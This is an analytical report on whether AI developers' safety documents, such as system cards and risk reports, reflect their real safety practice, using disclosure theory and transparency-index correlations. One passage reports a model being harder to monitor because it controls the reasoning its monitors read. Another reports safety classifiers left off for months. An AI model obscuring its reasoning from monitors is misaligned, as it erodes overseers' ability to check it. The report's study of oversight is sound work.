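# Whether AI Developers' Safety Documentation Tracks Their Safety Practice

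## What safety reports describe and what outsiders cannot see

Safety documentation is what an AI developer publishes about the risks, tests and safeguards of its models. Regulators, customers, journalists and researchers depend on it because they rarely see the developer's work directly, and many of them take a fuller document as a sign of a more careful developer. That inference needs evidence, because the developer decides what to leave out.

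Most safety documentation takes one of three forms. The first, the system card (or model card), accompanies a particular model and describes its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), protections for users under 18, and controls on the model's use inside the company. It also includes unwelcome results. For example, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, partly because Astra has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read.

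In a risk report, a developer covers all its models together and argues that they pose a particular overall level of risk. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what they can do and the measures the company has in place. System cards follow a different schedule. Anthropic issues one with every release and uses it to update the most recent risk report, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

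A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets out to identify the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. The company's summary, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, adds that the company will watch for models reaching those levels and prepare countermeasures in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

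### Document, practice and outcome

"How safe" a developer is can refer to three separate things, which are easy to conflate when reading a system card. The first is the document itself. The second is the developer's practice, meaning what it does, published or not, to test, safeguard and govern its models. The third is the outcome, meaning how the models behave once people use them and what harm follows.

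One of Anthropic's risk reports gave a wrong picture of its safety practice, apparently without anyone at the company realising. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that these classifiers did not run for eleven months on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Anthropic published the inaccurate report in February, while the classifiers were still off, and had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in it.

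The fault seems to have caused no harm. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 of them. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from contractors hired to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Someone judging Anthropic's practice by the harm it caused would therefore have missed the fault, as would someone relying on the February report. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Outsiders know about this only because the company disclosed it.

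Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, enough detail to judge whether its result would carry over to other settings, or any way to tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They add that some of the missing detail is confidential for good reason, so publishing more would not solve the problem. They propose independent auditors with access to company records, staff and model internals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

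Asking a developer directly does not always produce a full answer. The office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about three security incidents that the company had disclosed after reviewing 141,006 runs. In a follow-up letter, the office listed questions that Anthropic had still not fully answered, including whether the company could affirm that these were the only incidents. Even a sympathetic reader cannot see what a report omits. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August document moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic because it revealed faults the company did not have to disclose, but only on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

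### Four combinations of report and practice

If document and practice can vary separately, a developer can be in any of four positions.

| | Careful practice | Careless practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Full report** | Thorough tests and working safeguards, described at length | Hasty tests or faulty safeguards, described at length |
| **Thin report** | Thorough tests and working safeguards, mostly unpublished | Hasty tests or faulty safeguards, mostly unpublished |

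Outsiders can see how detailed a developer's safety report is, but not how careful the developer is. How much they can infer from the report depends on how often careful and careless developers publish thin ones. Suppose an industry has ten careful developers and ten careless ones, and that six of the careful and eight of the careless publish thin reports. Of the fourteen developers with thin reports, six are careful, so seeing a thin report lowers the chance that its developer is careful from 50% to 43%, a change hardly worth acting on. If only two careful developers and nine careless ones published thin reports, the chance would fall to 18%, and a thin report would be a real warning.

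Nobody has these counts for AI. To get them, someone would have to sort developers into careful and careless without relying on their documents, but outsiders cannot see how developers work. A report alone, whether thin or full, therefore cannot show whether its developer is careful.

The broadest count of how often companies are silent about AI risks comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which covers large companies in general. *Unmitigated?* sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It gathered 539 public documents from these 200 companies, including an annual report from each. A language model coded the relevant passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise publicly that the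 risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described doing anything about it.

Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Most of the silent companies in the top 100 must use AI, since 96 of the 100 deploy it in their operations or products. But their silence doesn't show that they do nothing about the risks. At least three of them reported some measure against AI risks, because 71 of the top 100 did so and only 68 acknowledged any particular risk. Saeri and colleagues stress that, with so little published, an outsider cannot distinguish a company that manages its AI risks well without saying so from one that does not manage them at all.

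The study is more useful for understanding the general problem than the leading AI laboratories. It sampled listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It does include 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Of those 13, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems act against the goals of their designers or users. It is unclear from their public documents whether the other 85% work on misalignment. The researchers also invited the 178 companies for which they had contact details to send corrections and missing documents, and 16 responded.

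### Three different questions

"Does documentation track practice?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Whether documentation tracks practice can mean whether, at a given time, the developers that report more fully are also more careful. A customer choosing between suppliers wants to know this, and a comparison across developers can answer it if someone has a trustworthy measure of care.

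The question can also be whether a single developer grows more careful as its reports grow fuller, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know before requiring longer reports. The answer could be no even if the developers with fuller reports are the more careful ones at any given moment. For example, a company with a strong safety team might publish fuller reports and test more than its rivals every year, while its own testing gets worse from year to year and a growing communications staff makes its reports longer.

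The length of a system card is an especially poor guide to whether a developer tested one model better than another, because sensible decisions can shorten a card. Anthropic states that for models that do not push the frontier, it may skip some expensive investigations, such as uplift trials (studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has a dangerous capability if it already has the safeguards for that capability in place. A short card for a minor model may therefore reflect either a reasonable judgement about where to spend effort or haste, and readers must rely mostly on the developer's word to tell which.

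A card can also get longer without any change in the testing done before release. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in September, the month it came out. Some changes explained existing tests and their limits more clearly, one corrected health-test scores after the company found a misconfiguration, and others added appendices on further models and a new product. These changes are useful to readers, but they lengthened the card after OpenAI had already decided to release the model.

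### What a rank correlation can show

Comparisons across developers usually come down to a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two orderings of the same developers agree. Take four invented developers: Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm. A reader of their reports ranks them in that order, Ash's being the fullest. An inspector with complete access ranks their practice and puts Birch first, Ash second, Cedar third and Elm fourth. The usual formula, Spearman's, works from the gap *d* between each developer's two ranks. With *n* developers and no ties,

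ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Ash and Birch each differ by one place between the two lists, and Cedar and Elm hold the same place in both. The squared gaps add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the inspector's order had been the exact reverse of the reader's, the squared gaps would have totaled 20 and ρ would have been −1. A value near 0 means that a developer's place in one list is little help in predicting its place in the other.

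With only four developers, a rank correlation of 0.8 is almost no evidence that documentation tracks practice. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings (the identical order and the three that swap a pair of neighbours) give a correlation of 0.8 or more. A random ranking of the developers' practice would therefore reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

Real comparisons of AI developers tend to include eight or nine, which is only slightly better. At that size, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in twenty. A result of 0.5 across eight developers is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. One developer can also change the result substantially. If seven of eight developers keep the same relative order in both lists, and the eighth comes first for its reports and last for its practice, that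 one company lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

A study this small would also miss a real but moderate link between documentation and practice more often than it found one, so a result near zero would not prove that the two are unrelated. Saeri and colleagues used a somewhat larger sample of 23 AI risks. They compared how severe experts judged each risk to be with how many companies acknowledged it, found a rank correlation of −0.16, and called the two uncorrelated. But the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 0.28, so companies could still have a fairly strong tendency to acknowledge the most severe risks least. Researchers who study frontier AI cannot simply collect more cases, because there are not many more developers.

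Another problem would remain at any sample size. AI has no equivalent of the inspector in the example, who has complete access to all four companies, so every study has to use a substitute.

Several kinds of evidence still bear on the three questions. Theories of signalling (displays of quality that are hard to fake) give reasons to expect a link between documentation and practice, while theories of decoupling (a gap between an organisation's documents and its conduct) give reasons to doubt one. Ratings allow a direct comparison across developers. For example, scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates disclosure out of 100, can be compared with grades on the AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel assesses safety practices. Outside tests measure how the models behave instead of relying on the panel's opinion. Checks of individual claims and promises in the reports establish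 whether a developer did what it wrote. Fully documented releases that later proved faulty show how much a long report can miss. For some thinly documented releases, details of the practice have since emerged and show whether the developer was careful or negligent. Changes in developers' conduct after someone began to score or require disclosure are the most direct evidence on the question about one developer over time. Studies of other industries, where far more firms have published reports, supply the large samples that AI lacks.

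## Why fuller reports might or might not go with careful practice

The best-known argument for a link between disclosure and quality comes from economics. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. The buyer knows a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent or say something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would earn more by saying "at least seven", so a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, and one who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Buyers therefore pay only for the smallest number consistent with what the seller said, so the seller does best to state the true number.

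With many sellers, the best firm discloses first to set itself apart, then the best of those still silent does the same, and so on until only the worst firm, which has nothing to gain by disclosing, stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything.

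If AI developers behaved as the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts, those with good safety practice would publish the details, those with middling practice would also publish to avoid being taken for worse, and a thin report would suggest poor practice. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this prediction, many of them strong. The three that matter most for safety reports are that outsiders can check the claims, that disclosure costs little, and that readers are suspicious of omissions.

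### Testing the conditions against safety reports

Grossman confined the argument to claims that an outsider can easily check, such as a diamond's weight. That excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't specific enough to verify. Safety reports contain both kinds of claim. If a developer publishes a model's score on a public set of jailbreak prompts, anyone with access to the model can run the same prompts. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a monitor was running inside the company or that staff read the transcripts it flagged.

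Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Readers of a system card usually can't tell, because a missing result may only mean that the developer never ran the test.

Grossman thought a warranty could replace disclosure for qualities that are too costly to verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so the maker can guarantee it against breakdown. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. This would work better for frequent, traceable failures than for rare catastrophes, which might not occur for years and might cost more than the developer could pay.

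The cost of disclosure gives good developers a reason to stay silent too. Suppose that developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing a full report costs each of them *c* on the same scale. Readers value a silent developer at *P*, the average quality of all the silent ones. A developer of quality *x* then publishes only if *x* − *c* is at least *P*, so the silent ones are those between 0 and *P* + *c*. Their average quality is (*P* + *c*)/2. Setting this equal to *P* gives *P* = *c*, so every developer below 2*c* stays silent. If *c* is 10, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent. If *c* is 30, the bottom three-fifths do, including some of above-average quality.

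In practice, the cost of publishing differs between developers, and outsiders don't know each developer's cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) presents a general model of this situation, which also covers firms with no information to disclose by treating their cost as infinite. Suppose that half of the developers in the example can publish at no cost and the other half can't publish at all, perhaps because they never ran the tests. Readers would then value a silent developer at about 41, compared with 50 for a developer they knew nothing about. Of every hundred developers, 50 would be silent because they had no choice and about 21 because they preferred to hide a quality below 41. Readers can't tell these two groups apart, so silence lowers their estimate only slightly.

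When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found many forecasts of bad news, which the classical models without random costs rule out. A firm with a low disclosure cost will reveal results that another firm would hide. An unusually frank system card may likewise show that the developer can publish easily, perhaps because it has a large communications team or a relaxed legal department, rather than that its practice is better. The same paper shows that, contrary to a common belief, disclosure costs need not lead some firms to stay silent. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so damaging that even firms with moderate costs disclose. AI developers would face similar pressure to disclose if readers thought that a silent developer might well be catastrophically careless.

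Some of the obstacles to fuller reporting on child safety are legal. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that US law forbids anyone to generate child sexual abuse material deliberately, even to test a model. Developers therefore report either testing harmless stand-ins or avoiding such tests. They also typically describe their safety mechanisms only in outline, in a field where offenders work together to get around them. A short section on child safety is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful developer faces the same law and the same offenders.

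Even when claims are easy to make and check, unravelling fails if readers are too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which one player could disclose information to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence, and the informed players predicted this accurately on average. Readers of safety reports get little such feedback, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

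People seem able to use incomplete information when it is honest. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, let participants hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided the poor systems at high rates, and their decisions improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But the experimenters decided what to show, so participants never had to judge why a seller had left something out. Erlei and colleagues warn that real developers can be selective about what they include in a voluntary model card.

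Sceptical readers also have to care enough to act. Dranove and Jin list the assumption that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. A company that buys a coding model gains little from the developer's precautions against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people. If customers choose on price and capability, a developer loses few sales by not reporting those precautions, so the pressure to disclose has to come from regulators, journalists or its own staff.

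The disclosure models therefore apply best to specific results that outsiders can reproduce and that a developer could publish without legal or security risk. Leaving out such a result is suspicious, but a developer's silence about its internal safeguards is much harder to interpret.

### How writing a report could improve practice

Fuller reports might also go with careful practice because writing them changes the practice. A developer that reports on cyberattacks needs someone to run the tests, and that person may find a fault that the company then fixes. An employee who asks three teams how a safeguard works may discover that they disagree. The developer could become more careful in these ways even if it began the report only for publicity.

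People writing a safety report check only what they think to check. Anthropic, for instance, didn't notice its switched-off classifiers while writing the February risk report. Emissions reporting is a more encouraging precedent. Saeri and colleagues note that British listed companies cut their emissions relative to European peers once they had to report them. Either investor pressure or the work of measuring emissions could explain the cuts.

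### Suspicion and decoupling

Legitimacy theory gives almost the opposite reason for publishing, which is that an organisation depends on public acceptance and works to repair it when it is in doubt. The companies with the most to explain may therefore publish the most. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes this motive among firms that adopt voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and fish. Some firms adopt a standard so they can charge more, and others because they think it is right, but those scrutinised by campaigners may do so to show that they are responsible.

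An AI developer whose chatbot had just harmed a teenager would have more reason to publish a long report on protecting young users than a rival with a clean record. A reader comparing the two reports would then mistake the less careful company for the more careful one. The developer might also improve its safeguards, so a report that follows a scandal isn't proof of bad faith.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how an organisation's work can differ for years from the documents that describe it. They argue that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures that society regards as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. When safety and pollution became public issues, for example, organisations added programmes and professionals to deal with them. But following such rules closely often conflicts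 with efficiency, so organisations keep the formal structure, let daily work diverge from it, and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. Safety frameworks could have spread among AI developers in this way, because outsiders expect a serious developer to have one.

Scholars call the resulting gap decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy and doesn't follow it. Anthropic's switched-off classifiers nearly fit this definition, but they fit Meyer and Rowan's explanation less well because nobody seems to have intended the gap.

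In means–ends decoupling, an organisation does what its policy says and still fails to achieve the policy's aim. For example, the developer of an image generator might remove pictures of children from the training data to stop the model from producing sexual images of children. Kale and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used eyeglasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. Even with 94% of the images of children removed, models could still generate children wearing glasses. A developer could therefore filter its data thoroughly and describe the filtering accurately, yet its model could still produce the images that the filtering was meant to prevent. An auditor who only compared the report with the company's records would not detect this failure.

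Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is the more common and consequential form. Organisations that can't tell whether their methods work monitor and evaluate them more. Their internal structures grow more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. An AI developer in this position might employ a growing staff to run and document tests of doubtful value. Its system cards would be accurate and get longer every year, but its models would become no safer.

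Reducing one form of decoupling may also worsen the other. Wijen argues that this happens in opaque fields, where outsiders struggle to observe what firms do, trace its effects and measure the results. To stop firms from adopting a standard in name only, its designers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But such rules work poorly for complicated and varied problems. Frontier AI seems to be an opaque field in Wijen's sense. If a regulator required every developer to run the same biological-risk test, outsiders could easily check compliance, but the test might be a poor guide to the risk from a model with unusual tools or users.

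### What rewards do to the signal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people gain by scoring well on it. Dranove and Jin describe how this can happen with hospital report cards, which may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. The published results improve, but patients may be worse off. They also cite theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest more in it and less in others.

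A numerical example shows how much information a safety report could lose in this way. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones publish full reports. The chance that a developer with a full report is careful is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

A full report therefore raises a reader's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to about 73%. If customers and journalists begin to reward full reports, 70% of the careless developers might respond by publishing them, while the careful ones carry on as before. The estimate after reading a full report would then be 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%, so the reader would learn almost nothing from it about whether the developer is careful. No developer would have become less careful, and the industry would appear to have improved, because the share of developers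 publishing full reports would have risen from 55% to 75%.

A thin report becomes less informative too. Before the rewards, 22% of developers with thin reports were careful, and afterwards 40% are.

The result would be better if writing a report sometimes made a developer careful. In an industry of 100 developers, the rewards led 20 careless ones to write full reports. If writing them made ten of those developers careful, 50 of the 75 developers with full reports would be careful, or 67%. Full reports would still be a weaker signal than before the rewards, but the scoring scheme would have improved practice at ten developers.

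Rewards also do more damage when a careless developer can easily imitate a careful one. A developer can copy the headings of a rival's system card in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to produce the results of a long trial with outside participants without either running the trial or lying.

### Why careful testing can make a report look worse

A developer that tests harder finds more faults, so an honest report of its findings can look worse than a careless rival's. Suppose a careful developer's model has 10 serious faults and its tests catch 80% of them, while a careless rival's model has 20 and its tests catch 20%. The careful developer reports 8 faults and the rival reports 4. A reader who compares only these counts would prefer the rival's model, even though it has twice as many serious faults.

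Developers that look harder for problems tend to have more to report. Anthropic found its three security incidents by reviewing its own runs, and a company that had reviewed none would have had nothing to report. OpenAI's unwelcome finding about monitoring Astra also depended on someone measuring it. Readers can partly correct for this if a report states how much testing was done, though they still can't tell how skilled the testers were. Eight faults found in a thousand hours of testing mean something different from eight found in ten hours.

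If readers punish developers for reporting faults, developers have a reason to look less hard for them. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that a duty to disclose can have this effect when information is costly to acquire. A drug company that must publish all its findings on side effects might run fewer studies of them. Similarly, an AI developer could skip a test whose result it would have to publish, and its report would still contain no false statements.

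Given the detection effect, a careful developer would tend to rank higher when reports are scored on how fully they describe the developer's tests, but could rank lower when they are scored on how reassuring the results are. Studies that rate safety documentation need to state which they measure.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What the evidence would show if it holds |
|---|---|
| Disclosure models | More careful developers report more fully, especially on results that outsiders can check and that cost little to publish |
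| Writing improves practice | A developer's practice improves after it starts reporting on a topic, and improves less on topics it leaves out |
| Legitimacy theory | Developers publish more after scandals or criticism, whether or not their practice was good |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Checks of specific claims and promises find that developers have not done what they wrote |
| Means–ends decoupling | Developers keep their promises, but their models still fail outside tests or cause harm |
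| Goodhart's law | The link between reports and practice weakens once someone rewards full reports, most of all on items that are easy to imitate |
| Detection effect | Developers that test more report more faults, and outsiders find fewer faults that those developers had missed |

Several of these predictions can be true together. A positive correlation across developers would fit both the disclosure models and the idea that writing improves practice, and only the order of events within each company could distinguish them. A correlation near zero would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that reports and practice are unrelated, or that careful developers publish more because they have good results to show while developers under suspicion publish just as much to win back trust.

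## Transparency scores compared with other safety ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores disclosure, and the AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices, rank eight developers similarly. But much of that agreement could arise even if disclosure and practice were unrelated.

### How the two ratings work

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company earns a point for disclosing the information an indicator covers, regardless of the quality of the conduct it discloses. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, such as the level of risk at which it would hold a model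 back, whether those thresholds are strict or lax.

Seven of the companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, and used an AI agent to find material they had missed. Two members of the team scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their initial scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. This increase is larger than the final gap between Anthropic and Google, or between Google and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

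The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public documents such as system cards, research papers and company policies, along with news reports and outside test results. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

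A panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. Panellists graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the panellists disagreed.

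### Eight developers in both ratings

| Developer | FMTI score | FMTI rank | Safety Index score | Safety Index rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
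| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The ranks run from 1 to 8 among these eight developers only. The squared gaps between them add up to 18, so Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79.

This figure and the other correlations in this section were calculated for this report. Two unrelated rankings of eight developers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the correlation is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.96.

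Most of the agreement between the FMTI and the Safety Index comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places in both. Among the other five developers, the correlation is only 0.2. DeepSeek is the largest exception, scoring slightly higher than Meta on the FMTI but only about a third as high as Meta on the Safety Index. Without DeepSeek, the overall correlation would rise to 0.93.

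The ratings also cover different periods. The FMTI covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 or Grok 3, while the Safety Index includes evidence from a year later. A company's ranking can change considerably in that time. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Safety Index.

Even a reliable correlation of 0.79 wouldn't show that reporting and care affect each other. Companies under closer scrutiny from governments and journalists might both test more and publish more.

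### Why the agreement is partly circular

A more serious problem is that the Safety Index is partly a rating of documents. One of its six domains, Information Sharing, grades companies mainly on openness and also covers their public positions on regulation. If the panel could observe practice directly, comparing this domain with the others would be a useful test of whether open companies are also careful.

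| Company | Information Sharing | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | D− | F | F |

Across the nine companies, Information Sharing grades have a rank correlation of about 0.92 with Risk Assessment grades and 0.98 with Safety Frameworks grades. (Companies with the same grade each get the average of their ranks.) Taken at face value, these correlations would mean that a company's openness almost perfectly predicts how carefully it handles safety.

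But the panel's evidence about practice came mostly from what companies had published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The institute also can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

An invented example shows how much relying on published information can inflate the agreement between transparency scores and other safety ratings. Four developers take different numbers of safety measures and publish different shares of them. A panel credits only the measures it can read about.

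| Developer | Measures taken | Share published | Measures the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Birch | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Cedar | 24 | 25% | 6 |
| Elm | 15 | 20% | 3 |

The share of its safety measures that a developer publishes has a rank correlation of 0 with the number it takes, so a developer's openness does not indicate how careful it is. The share published does have a correlation of 1 with the number of measures the panel sees. Birch takes the fewest measures but finishes second, one place ahead of Cedar, which takes the most.

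The real panel was more discerning than this, but several of its grades also depended on disclosure. In the Safety Frameworks domain, the panel graded companies' published frameworks, and the four companies without one all received a D− or an F. One Risk Assessment indicator covers how openly a company describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F in the governance domain, where some panellists found little to evaluate and others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

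The survey adds to the problem because answering it counts in a company's favour under Information Sharing, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains. The five companies that answered hold the top five places in the overall ranking, though Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, by only 0.01.

Dropping the Information Sharing domain doesn't remove the circularity. Averaging each company's letter grades in the other five domains leaves the eight developers in the same order, so the correlation with the FMTI stays at 0.79. The overlap is in the evidence behind those other grades, so reweighting the domains can't remove it. Information Sharing correlates somewhat less strongly, at about 0.82, with Current Harms, the domain that draws most on outside safety tests and reported incidents. With nine companies, the difference between 0.82 and 0.92 could easily be chance.

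Some of the panel's evidence came from outside the companies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but panellists marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children and to "undress" people in photographs, and gave it an F for Current Harms. The Safety Index therefore contains some information about practice beyond what companies choose to disclose, but the published grades don't show how much. Company documents can also be informative about practice, since detailed test results are hard to produce without testing.

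### What a high transparency score covers

The companies that disclose the most are missing from the comparison. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) lead the FMTI by a wide margin, but the Safety Index rates none of them because it concentrates on developers of the most capable models. All three sell AI mainly to other businesses.

Adding these three companies could change the correlation greatly. Across 11 developers, it would be 0.92 if the Safety Index panel had ranked the three above Anthropic in the same order as the FMTI, and about −0.3 if it had ranked them below Mistral. Both cases are extreme, but the Safety Index rules out neither. The 0.79 applies only to the companies that both groups of researchers chose to rate.

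Much of the FMTI also has little to do with safety. Of its 100 indicators, 20 concern training data, 9 concern computing power and its environmental cost, and 12 concern how many people use a model and for what. IBM earned all 34 of the points for the resources that go into a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, shows that the four business-focused companies earned around five times as many of these points on average as the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that some companies may treat their computing resources as a competitive secret. A developer's score for these resources may therefore reflect its legal exposure and its customers more than its attitude to risk.

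Developers can earn some points just by disclosing that they lack the information. For example, a developer that trains its model on another company's computers may not know how much energy the training used, but it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company that would have the figure. This rule is sensible for a measure of transparency, but it makes the total score harder to interpret as a sign of careful management.

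Ten of the FMTI's indicators deal most directly with model safety. Five cover risks, including whether the company tested for them before release and which outsiders took part. The other five cover mitigations, including how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and whether it measured how well its safeguards work.

| Company | Total FMTI score | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
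|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's total score is less than half of Writer's, yet OpenAI earned seven of the ten safety points and Writer earned four. Google scored six points more than OpenAI overall but earned only three of those safety points. A customer looking for the supplier that reports most fully on safety could easily pick the wrong one by relying on the total score.

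Across the eight developers that both indexes cover, these ten indicators together have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the Safety Index, compared with 0.79 for the total FMTI score. This suggests that irrelevant indicators are not the only reason for the weak link between the FMTI and safety practice, since excluding them should otherwise have raised the correlation. The risk indicators alone reach 0.79 and the mitigation indicators alone 0.59. These figures are rough, because a five-point scale leaves many companies tied, and one more disclosure by Meta or Mistral would shift them noticeably.

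### Grading what companies promise

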